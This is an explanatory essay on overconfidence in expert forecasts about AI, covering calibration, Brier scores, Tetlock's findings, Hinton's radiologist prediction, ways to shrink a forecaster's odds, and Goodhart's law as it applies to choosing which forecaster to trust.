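Novices who defer to a forecaster usually adopt the forecaster's degree of certainty along with the opinion. If the forecaster says 99% when 70% would be right, everyone who defers makes the same mistake, even if the forecaster is right about which way things are going. Prominent forecasters may be especially prone to this error, because audiences and journalists tend to prefer people who sound sure.

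### Several errors with one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three errors that researchers have called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overestimating one's rank among other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A forecaster can be too sure either by giving probabilities that are too extreme, so that events she calls 95% likely happen only 75% of the time, or by giving ranges that are too narrow, so that the truth falls outside her 90% ranges more than 10% of the time.

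People very often give ranges that are too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. A forecaster this overconfident who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2038 would need a range of about 24 years. Since AGI can't arrive in the past, nearly all the extra years would have to come after 2038.

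Overestimating how one compares with others is a separate problem. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they have done but wrongly believe that they have done worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate how well they have done but wrongly believe that they have done better than others. Predicting AGI is difficult, so a forecaster who says that others know more than he does may still be much too sure of his dates.

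An extreme probability can be justified. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that her lottery ticket will lose is probably well calibrated. In arguments about AI, people often call a forecast overconfident when they only mean that they disagree with it. A critic who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance may call a forecaster who gives it 50% overconfident, even though the critic's own forecast is more extreme, because it implies 90% confidence that AGI won't arrive by then. Similarly, a P(doom) of 1% is as extreme as one of 99%, and either needs strong evidence.

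### What a false 99% costs

Suppose a forecaster says 99% about many events, of which 70% happen. Her squared error is 0.0001 when the event happens and 0.9801 when it doesn't, so her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.9801, or 0.294. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21. In general, when events happen with frequency p and the forecaster always says q:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

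The first term is the error that remains even if the forecaster states the right probability, and the second is the penalty for stating a different one. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster who says 99% does worse, even though she is right about which outcome is more likely.

The Brier score understates the harm when people act on the forecast. A forecaster who is 99% sure should be willing to stake $99 to win $1. If she won 70 of 100 such bets, she would gain $70 and lose $2,970. If she said 99.99%, her Brier score would hardly change (0.300), but she should accept bets of $9,999 against $1 and would lose about $300,000 over 100 of them. Someone who stops saving for retirement because she is sure that AGI will come first is making this kind of bet.

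### Fame, status and accuracy

The best-known evidence that famous experts forecast badly comes from Tetlock's study of political and economic predictions. Begley reports in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that the study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits. Tetlock typically offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. Tetlock followed the results for almost 20 years. He said in an interview on Shrink Rap Radio that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, and events they called 70% likely happened about 50% of the time.

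Tetlock found that doctorates, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that more famous experts were less accurate. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports that experts who weighed considerations on both sides tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). Both correlations are modest. The second means that thinking style and public attention share about 8% of their variation, so fame is weak evidence of how an individual forecaster thinks.

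Tetlock thinks that cause and effect run both ways, with journalists seeking out overconfident experts and overconfident experts seeking out journalists. The journalists' preference alone is enough to distort what the public hears. Suppose 20 forecasters in 100 are overconfident, and journalists quote each of them four times as often as each of the other 80. Half of all quoted forecasts will then come from those 20, even if fame has made nobody more confident.

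A bold forecast that comes true also attracts attention. Tetlock calls experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". He tells WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that foxes are right more often. Denrell and Fang found something similar among people who correctly predicted extreme economic outcomes. Someone who discovers a forecaster through his most famous success therefore sees an unrepresentative part of his record.

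In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock chose difficult and controversial questions and left out those that experts would find too easy to be worth asking. Easy questions would have made the experts look better. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but it helps forecasters of AGI or extinction less, because their questions are about as difficult and controversial as any.

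Esteem among colleagues is different from fame with the public. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. After brief introductions, participants rated how well they and each of the others would do on factual questions about their field. They largely agreed about who the real experts were, and their self-ratings correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94). They gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

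These ratings were a poor guide to who did well. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops in the first round of answers, and from −0.47 to 0.12 in a second round, after discussion. A negative correlation means that highly rated people were closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but five of the six were negative in the second round, with an average of about −0.2. With 13 to 25 people in each workshop, the researchers could easily have missed a small real advantage, so it seems safer to conclude that the ratings were a weak guide than that they were useless.

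The group's average after discussion did about as well as, or better than, the most highly regarded person's answers, with one slight exception. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which covers a later exercise with 76 participants, also reports no clear difference in performance by age, title or employer. The 54 people who had published at least one technical report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

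For a newcomer to AI, these results suggest giving a little weight to a forecaster's reputation among other specialists and none to public fame. The two are hard to separate, because people who write about AI risk often learn whom to respect from the same podcasts and newspapers as everybody else.

### Why audiences reward confidence

Paul Price and Eric Stone tested whether people prefer overconfident advisers by showing college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise. Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment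 producers*, report the same preference in three experiments. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct judgements the students thought he had made.

Competition makes advisers sound even more confident. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), people sold advice to others. Confidence helped them sell it, and they were more overconfident when they competed with other sellers than when each was paired with one customer. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) describes an experiment of Moore's in which volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four advisers after seeing how confident each was, but not his guess. The more confident advisers sold more, and the advice became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared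 when buyers no longer chose between competing advisers.

Some advisers may knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit from it, as recent research cited by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) suggests. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. A forecaster's public number may therefore be more extreme than the one he would bet on.

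Audiences find overconfident people less credible once they can see their mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues presented people with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one less so. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. According to the British Psychological Society, this reversed when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness had been confident about the right things.

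This correction needs feedback on the adviser's accuracy. *Cheap talk and credibility* found that when such feedback is unavailable or costly to get, people go back to trusting confidence, and that they are less likely to check confident advice. Forecasts of AGI and extinction closely fit these conditions, and even checking a forecaster's older predictions can take days.

Thinking carefully about AI may not protect readers from favoring overconfident forecasters. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this preference disappeared when there was little uncertainty. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking seemed to like the overconfident adviser more.

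Writers who say that AI will certainly kill everyone, or that it is certainly a fad, get attention more easily than those who give a 90% range of 40 years. Audiences also overlook the uncertainty that forecasters do express. The AI 2027 scenario has a single year in its title, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the main forecasters behind the model that replaced it, give 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence that are more than a century apart.

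### Ranges that cannot all be right

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers about 30 questions on what AI would be able to do by 2027 and 2030. For half of them, he requested a probability, and for the other half, a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini had noticed that many people had very confident views about AI but stated them too vaguely for anyone to refute.

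*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that readers were asked what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Anyone could have been certain of being right by answering 0 to 100%, but readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. For example, if five of ten readers say 60–80% and the other five say 90–99%, no result can fall inside more than five of the ranges, whereas nine should contain it if the readers are well calibrated.

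Carlini found the same pattern on all the questions, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who expected little from language models. His readers were volunteers and may have put less effort into their ranges than professional forecasters would. The test applies to the group, so it can't identify which individuals were overconfident, and some of the narrow ranges may have been justified.

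The same test works on prominent forecasters who give opposite probabilities. Suppose one is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and another is 95% sure that it won't. Whatever happens, one will have a squared error of 0.0025 and the other 0.9025, an average of 0.45. If both had said 50%, the average would have been 0.25. A novice who sees experts split into two very confident camps can infer that experts in this field are typically overconfident, even though she can't tell which camp is wrong.

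Experts can do better when they are asked for ranges and give wide ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts with what had happened since. Only one of the group's 90% ranges had failed, because AI had still not beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds. The essay's author says a second survey made him less impressed.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

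Geoffrey Hinton, one of the people who knew most about AI, made the best-known failed forecast about its effect on jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. He also compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

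The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether software could take over the reading of scans, but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depended on many things outside his expertise.

Hinton's prediction about software was too early but contained a good deal of truth. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foreseeing software that performs as well as doctors or better. A Spanish radiologist is more cautious in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, rating AI about equal to a general radiologist on emergency images of the chest, bones and joints, but below a specialist in those images. By early 2026, about three quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI medical devices authorised in the United States were for radiology, according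 to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its staff of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

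Part of the explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A doctor can also catch things that more accurate software misses. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University gives a hypothetical example in which a system finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan and a radiologist finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5% of the nodules.

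Hinton has since admitted the mistake. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He went further in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), calling the prediction "way early". He explained that cheaper and faster readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his picture of the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and had found a job in which he only interpreted scans.

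Some students probably took Hinton's advice. The New Republic's article is by a young doctor who was at college in 2016 and knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. These few cases don't show how large the effect was, but those who listened gave up a well-paid profession that now has a shortage of workers.

Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is weak evidence about his other views. Townhall, an opinion site, uses it to argue against regulating AI, but an error about the demand for radiologists has little bearing on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside his forecast, but technicians do a different job from the doctors he was talking about. Hinton is also far less confident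 about P(doom), for which he calls 10% "not unreasonable", than he was about radiology, where he called his forecast "completely obvious". The episode is better evidence about forecasts in which a technical expert predicts what will happen in society from what AI will be able to do.

### Confident scepticism

Forecasters who were sure that AI would progress slowly have done badly too. A group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. It won, so their forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible.

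Some sceptical claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Carlini contrasts the claim that AIs can never reason with the claim that an AI will never beat a human at Go. The Go claim turned out to be wrong, but people can defend the other indefinitely by changing what they mean by reasoning. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist who explains Hinton's error to Xataka, says that clinical judgement cannot be automated. Hinton gave a deadline, but Morales gives no date or probability, so it is hard to see what could prove Morales wrong.

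Even careful reassurance can depend on a disputed assumption. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't make the leap to something like AGI. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a student who wants to know how likely that leap is.

She also cannot correct for overconfidence by always trusting the less alarmed forecaster. The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* reports that pundits in Tetlock's research gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true only 12% of the time, which offers some support for that rule. But those scenarios concerned politics and economics, where things often stay roughly the same, whereas forecasters who expected little change in AI benchmark scores have mostly been wrong.

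### Shrinking a forecaster's odds

Someone who suspects that a forecaster is overconfident can make his probabilities less extreme before using them. The simplest method works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at 50% and grows without limit as a probability approaches 100%. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds:

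| Stated probability | Odds | Square root of the odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 1.53 to 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.95 to 1 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 31.6 to 1 | 97% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Moving each probability halfway to 50% would be simpler still, but it would turn both 99% and 99.99% into about 75%, even though the first implies a one in a hundred chance of being wrong and the second one in ten thousand. Halving the log-odds keeps the two forecasts distinct. It also corrects one cause of overconfidence, which is counting the same evidence twice. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so a forecaster who starts at 50% and counts every piece twice ends up with the square of the correct odds, and halving the log-odds exactly reverses this.

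Tetlock's figures suggest that halving the distance in log-odds is about right for political experts, if forecasts are moved towards 33% instead of 50%. His questions had three possible answers, so an expert who knew nothing should have said 33%. This correction turns 90% into 68% and 70% into 52%. Events given those forecasts happened about 70% and 50% of the time.

Choosing the starting point matters much more for extinction. Halving every estimate's distance from 50% in log-odds would raise a sceptic's 0.12% to 3.4% and a concerned expert's 20% to 33%, so a correction for overconfidence would make both more alarmed. It makes more sense to shrink the forecaster's estimate towards what the reader would believe without it. If the forecaster says 50% and the reader would otherwise say 2%, halving the distance in log-odds gives 12.5%. If the reader would otherwise say 20%, it gives 33%. Much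 of the disagreement among experts on AI risk is about the right starting point, which has to be chosen before the formula can be applied.

It is also hard to tell how far to shrink a forecaster's probabilities toward 50%. Suppose a forecaster has made five long-range predictions at 90% and four have come true. If he is perfectly calibrated, the chance of this result is 33%. If his log-odds should be halved, so that his 90% really means 75%, the chance is 40%. The result is only 1.2 times as likely under the second possibility as under the first. Reaching odds of about 20 to 1 between the two would typically take 30 to 40 independent predictions.

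No prominent AI forecaster, including Hinton and Yudkowsky, has nearly that many clearly stated long-range forecasts that have been settled, and many of the settled ones aren't independent of each other. Short-range predictions are easier to collect, but a forecaster may be well calibrated about next year's benchmarks and badly overconfident about 2045.

A reader can still try several corrections and see whether her decision changes. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2035, halving his log-odds lowers it to 75%, and halving them again lowers it to 63%. A student who would choose the same degree at 63% as at 90% doesn't need to know how overconfident the forecaster is. A student who would leave university at 90% but stay at 75% should look for better evidence before acting on his forecast.

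## Goodhart's law applied to trust in an expert

Making a forecaster's odds less extreme can correct for his overconfidence, but not for how a newcomer chose to follow him. She probably chose him for a famous success, his standing, or because many people cite him. She can't observe his accuracy, so she uses these as proxies for it. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people select or optimise for the proxy.

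In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its most familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their simplest model, somebody sets a threshold and keeps only the options that score above it on the proxy.

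A Goodhart effect requires both an inaccurate proxy and someone selecting for high scores on it. Suppose a newspaper's ratings of forecasters are ten points too high for half of them and ten points too low for the rest. For a reader who picks a forecaster at random, the rating is right on average. A reader who picks the top-rated forecaster has probably picked one whose rating is too high. If every rating were ten points too high instead, the error would affect both readers equally, and they could correct it by subtracting ten.

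### From good advice to reputation

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who work on AI safety, have discussed which proxies a person should use to decide how much influence to give an expert. Shah explains the need for proxies as a series of shortcuts. Ideally, a person would compare every action open to her. That would take too long, so she considers only what experts suggest. Their suggestions are also hard to judge, so she follows the experts' recommendations and divides her money or time among them according to how much good she expects their advice to do. That good is hard to estimate too, so she uses something easier to judge, such as whether their beliefs have been accurate.

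Ngo stresses that accurate beliefs are only a proxy for good advice. In his example, a hypothetical version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil earns a lot of trust for his beliefs but has no preference between policies, so trusting him doesn't affect the choice of policy. Partly accurate beliefs can also lead to bad advice, such as Hinton's about training radiologists.

An outsider can see an expert's beliefs only through the predictions he has published. His track record leaves out whatever he never wrote down or stated too vaguely to score, and it makes people who avoid risky claims look better than they are. Ngo adds that some experts publish their independent impressions while others publish their all-things-considered beliefs. The first group will look more overconfident even if both are equally good at judging the evidence.

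Most newcomers never look up a forecaster's track record and rely instead on his reputation, which is an even worse proxy for good advice. People mention his correct predictions more often than his wrong ones, and they also admire him for qualities that have little to do with accuracy, such as writing well.

The correlation between an expert's reputation and the quality of their advice weakens with each step that links them. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between good advice and accurate beliefs, 0.7 between accurate beliefs and the visible record, and 0.7 between the record and reputation. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between reputation and good advice is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Reputation then accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the quality of experts' advice.

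Proxies that are closer to the target tend to be harder to judge. In Shah's rough marks out of ten, the accuracy of an expert's beliefs got 5 for ease of judging and 3 for how well it tracks the good the expert's advice will do. The effect that the expert's past recommendations would have had got 1 for ease and 7 for tracking. Ngo, who would rather combine experts' plans than their probabilities, gave calibrated probabilities only 2 for tracking and a coherent worldview 5. Shah gave coherence 2, because most people who count as experts are already coherent. These marks are guesses from an online discussion, but they show that two people who have thought hard about deference disagree about what to look for. Shah would use a mixture of all the available proxies.

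### The best record is partly luck

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional variant occurs whenever a proxy is the target plus some noise, because selecting for a high score on the proxy also selects for noise. A forecaster's record reflects both skill and luck, so choosing the forecaster with the best record selects partly for luck.

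Suppose record = skill + luck, on a scale where the average forecaster has 0 for each. If skill and luck are unrelated and both follow bell curves, the expected skill of a forecaster with a given record is:

E[skill | record] = record × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck))

The fraction is the share of the variance in records that comes from skill. It is the slope of the line that best predicts skill from the record, which is the covariance of skill and the record divided by the variance of the record. Because luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance is Var(skill) and the variance of the record is Var(skill) + Var(luck).

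If luck has a variance of 3 and skill a variance of 1, a forecaster with a record of 4 has an expected skill of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and expected luck of 3. Only about one forecaster in 44 has a record this good, but she still has a 12% chance of being less skilled than average.

The table shows what happens when a newcomer picks the best record from a larger and larger group.

| Forecasters compared | Typical best record | Expected skill | Expected luck |
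|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

A newcomer who compares more forecasters and picks the one with the best record tends to find someone more skilled, but her skill also falls further short of her record. If all the records are equally long, picking the best one is sensible, provided the newcomer assumes the forecaster is less skilled than her record suggests.

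Luck affects a forecaster's average less over a longer record. Averaging nine such records cuts the variance of luck from 3 to 1/3, so the formula multiplies the average by 3/4 instead of 1/4. A forecaster who averages 2 over nine records has an expected skill of 1.5 and deserves more trust than one with a single record of 4, whose expected skill is 1.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to correct, because people can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues that people can remove this kind of selection error in theory, but need certainty to do it. A newcomer to AI can't be certain how much of the variation in forecasters' records is luck.

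### Forecasters who predicted extreme events

Many people choose a forecaster for a single striking success without looking at the rest of the record. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so somebody who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to whatever they have just noticed predict extreme events more often, and so have more chances to be right.

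Suppose an extreme event happens in 5 quarters out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts one in 2 quarters and is right once. A reckless forecaster predicts one in 30 quarters and is right twice. The reckless forecaster has twice as many famous successes, but also 28 false alarms, compared with the careful forecaster's one.

Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of professional forecasters. They counted a forecast or outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who predicted more of the extreme outcomes made larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, was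 the least accurate. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the other experts.

Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a period of high inflation. Sohn credited an intuition he formed after visiting a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before this success, he ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

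A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short sample and that the correlation is partly built into the measure, because someone whose predictions are often far from the average will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also tend to make larger errors. The critic is right that the sample is short. The second point makes the result less surprising, but it hardly weakens the warning to a newcomer who knows a forecaster only by his successes.

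The result is harder to apply to AI. Inflation and interest rates often return to a normal range, so people who keep predicting extremes are often wrong. AI benchmark scores have kept rising, and people who expected fast progress have been right many times. A bold forecast that comes true is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness when it is about AI than when it is about inflation. But ten correct forecasts that all follow from expecting fast progress may amount to a single test, like the four AI results in the persuasion tournament.

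### When luck has heavier tails than skill

If skill and luck both follow bell curves, a better record always implies more skill on average. This may not hold if luck has heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are much more common than in a bell curve. Book sales and online audiences have heavy tails, with a few people getting thousands of times as much attention as the rest.

Suppose a forecaster's reputation is the sum of skill and ordinary luck, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One forecaster in a hundred also goes viral, which adds 10 points regardless of skill. A forecaster with a reputation of 4 almost certainly didn't go viral, so her expected skill is 2. A forecaster with a reputation of 10 almost certainly did, and subtracting those 10 points leaves 0, so her expected skill is only average. A newcomer would therefore do better to follow the forecaster with the lower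 reputation.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the goal and the error in the measure both follow bell curves, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation becomes negative. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they calculate that with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% can backfire. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than that of any proxy for accuracy about AGI.

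Lucky guesses are mainly a problem for reputation. Each forecast's Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so one lucky guess can improve the average over a long record only slightly, but it can attract any number of followers.

Skill may have heavy tails too. If it does and luck doesn't, the very best records belong to people who are exceptional, and there is no Goodhart effect. If Ngo is right about how concentrated original insight is, strict selection would be a good way to find ideas, but the people selected wouldn't necessarily be exceptionally good at putting probabilities on those ideas.

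Skill and luck may also be related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Selecting more strictly on the measure then drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Lighter tails make the goal fall faster in this example, whereas heavier tails made the problem worse in earlier work that assumed errors were unrelated to the goal.

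They also extend the formula for bell curves to related errors. With c for the covariance of skill and luck, it becomes:

E[skill | record] = record × (Var(skill) + c) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck) + 2c)

If reputation is the proxy for skill, and careful forecasters get less attention because they hedge, then skill and the proxy's error are negatively correlated. When skill has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 3 and their covariance is −1 (a correlation of −0.58), reputation is uncorrelated with skill, so a newcomer can learn nothing about skill from it. If the covariance is more negative, the most famous forecasters are on average worse than the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that the goal, here skill, varies more than the error, but nobody knows whether that is true of fame among AI forecasters.

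The evidence is mixed on whether the most successful people are the luckiest. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which early success attracts more success, and luck can outweigh merit so much that the two become negatively related. But *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarises a study by Liu and Tsay that compared academics' citations with other academics' ratings of the work in a survey. The gap between citations and merit was largest for moderately successful publications, because the highest recognition needed both quality and an early start. If reputations in AI forecasting work like citations, a newcomer should worry less about the most famous forecasters than about those just below them.

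### Trusting an expert on a new kind of question

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases where the proxy relates to the target differently from how it did in the cases people have observed. A forecaster may have an excellent record on elections or next year's benchmarks. People then trust him when he makes a claim about superintelligence with 99% confidence, although superintelligence is unlike anything in that record.

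Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, one of which is that a simple rule works well only near the data it came from. Suppose a quantity grows by 10t + 0.5t² over t years, and a forecaster predicts 10t. His one-year forecast is 10, but the true growth is 10.5, an error of about 5%. His 20-year forecast is 200, but the true growth is 400, an error of 50%. Nobody could tell from his score on one-year questions how large his 20-year error would be.

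The relationship between a measure and what it measures can also change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. AI forecasting might reach such a limit when AI systems take over most AI research, because all the existing track records come from a period when people did that research.

People make the same mistake when they trust someone's probabilities because he is good at raising new questions. Being among the first to ask whether advanced AI could kill everyone takes originality and a willingness to look foolish, but someone with both qualities may still lack the calibration needed to judge whether the probability is 5% or 99%.

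A newcomer can allow for this explicitly. Suppose a forecaster has been right 99% of the time when he was 99% sure about ordinary questions, but she thinks there is a one in five chance that the new question is so different that his answer is no better than a coin flip. If he is 99% sure of that answer, she should believe it with a probability of 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%. The chance that he is wrong rises from 1% to 11%, almost entirely because of her one-in-five guess, which she can't improve by collecting more of his ordinary predictions. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart for a similar reason: the change can come with little or no warning.

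### When people act on the proxy

Selecting a forecaster doesn't change his record, whereas causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes her students' grades, which teaches them nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of learning.

Agreement with an expert can lose its value as a sign of understanding in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers to AI safety understand the arguments about timelines. Of these, 80% reach an estimate close to a leading expert's, compared with 25% of the other 80. So 36 people agree with the expert, and 16 of them (44%) understand the arguments. Because agreement is a useful sign of understanding, a course organiser starts to judge her course by it and teaches everyone the expert's number. All 100 now agree, but the number who understand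 is still 20, so the share of those agreeing who understand falls from 44% to 20%.

If the expert is good, the newcomers' estimates may well be more accurate than before. But their judgement hasn't improved, so they will do no better on the next question and are no more likely to notice if the expert is wrong.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to whatever the chooser rewards. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

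A grant-maker could do something similar by accident if she notices that applicants who expect AGI soon tend to do more urgent work, and begins to favour them. This works until applicants find out. Then someone whose median is 2045 writes 2032 on the form, and the grant-maker can no longer infer much from a short timeline. Jobs and media attention can have the same effect if people learn which opinions win them. Few ambitious people need to lie, because they can talk more about the considerations their audience likes.

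Economists have looked for such incentives among professional forecasters. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, cites work suggesting that forecasters may gain by being more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel* (Houck) describes Owen Lamont's finding that forecasters often moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established. They may have been seeking attention, or felt secure enough to say what they had always thought.

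This also complicates Denrell and Fang's result. Denrell says they used the *Wall Street Journal* forecasts because those forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. If some of them did gain from standing out, they may have made extreme forecasts to get publicity, not because they were poor judges of inflation. The reason makes no difference to a newcomer who wants accurate forecasts.

### Is this only regression to the mean?

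A more ordinary result tends to follow an extreme one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The forecaster with a record of 4 should expect about 1 next time. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's law doesn't seem to have originally been about the regressional variant, and that a definition that included it would be very broad.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, since the skill-and-luck formula is the usual one for regression to the mean. Calling it a Goodhart effect adds only a reminder that the newcomer's way of choosing caused the problem. She didn't find this forecaster at random, and the more candidates she or her friends passed over, the more she should expect his record to overstate his skill.

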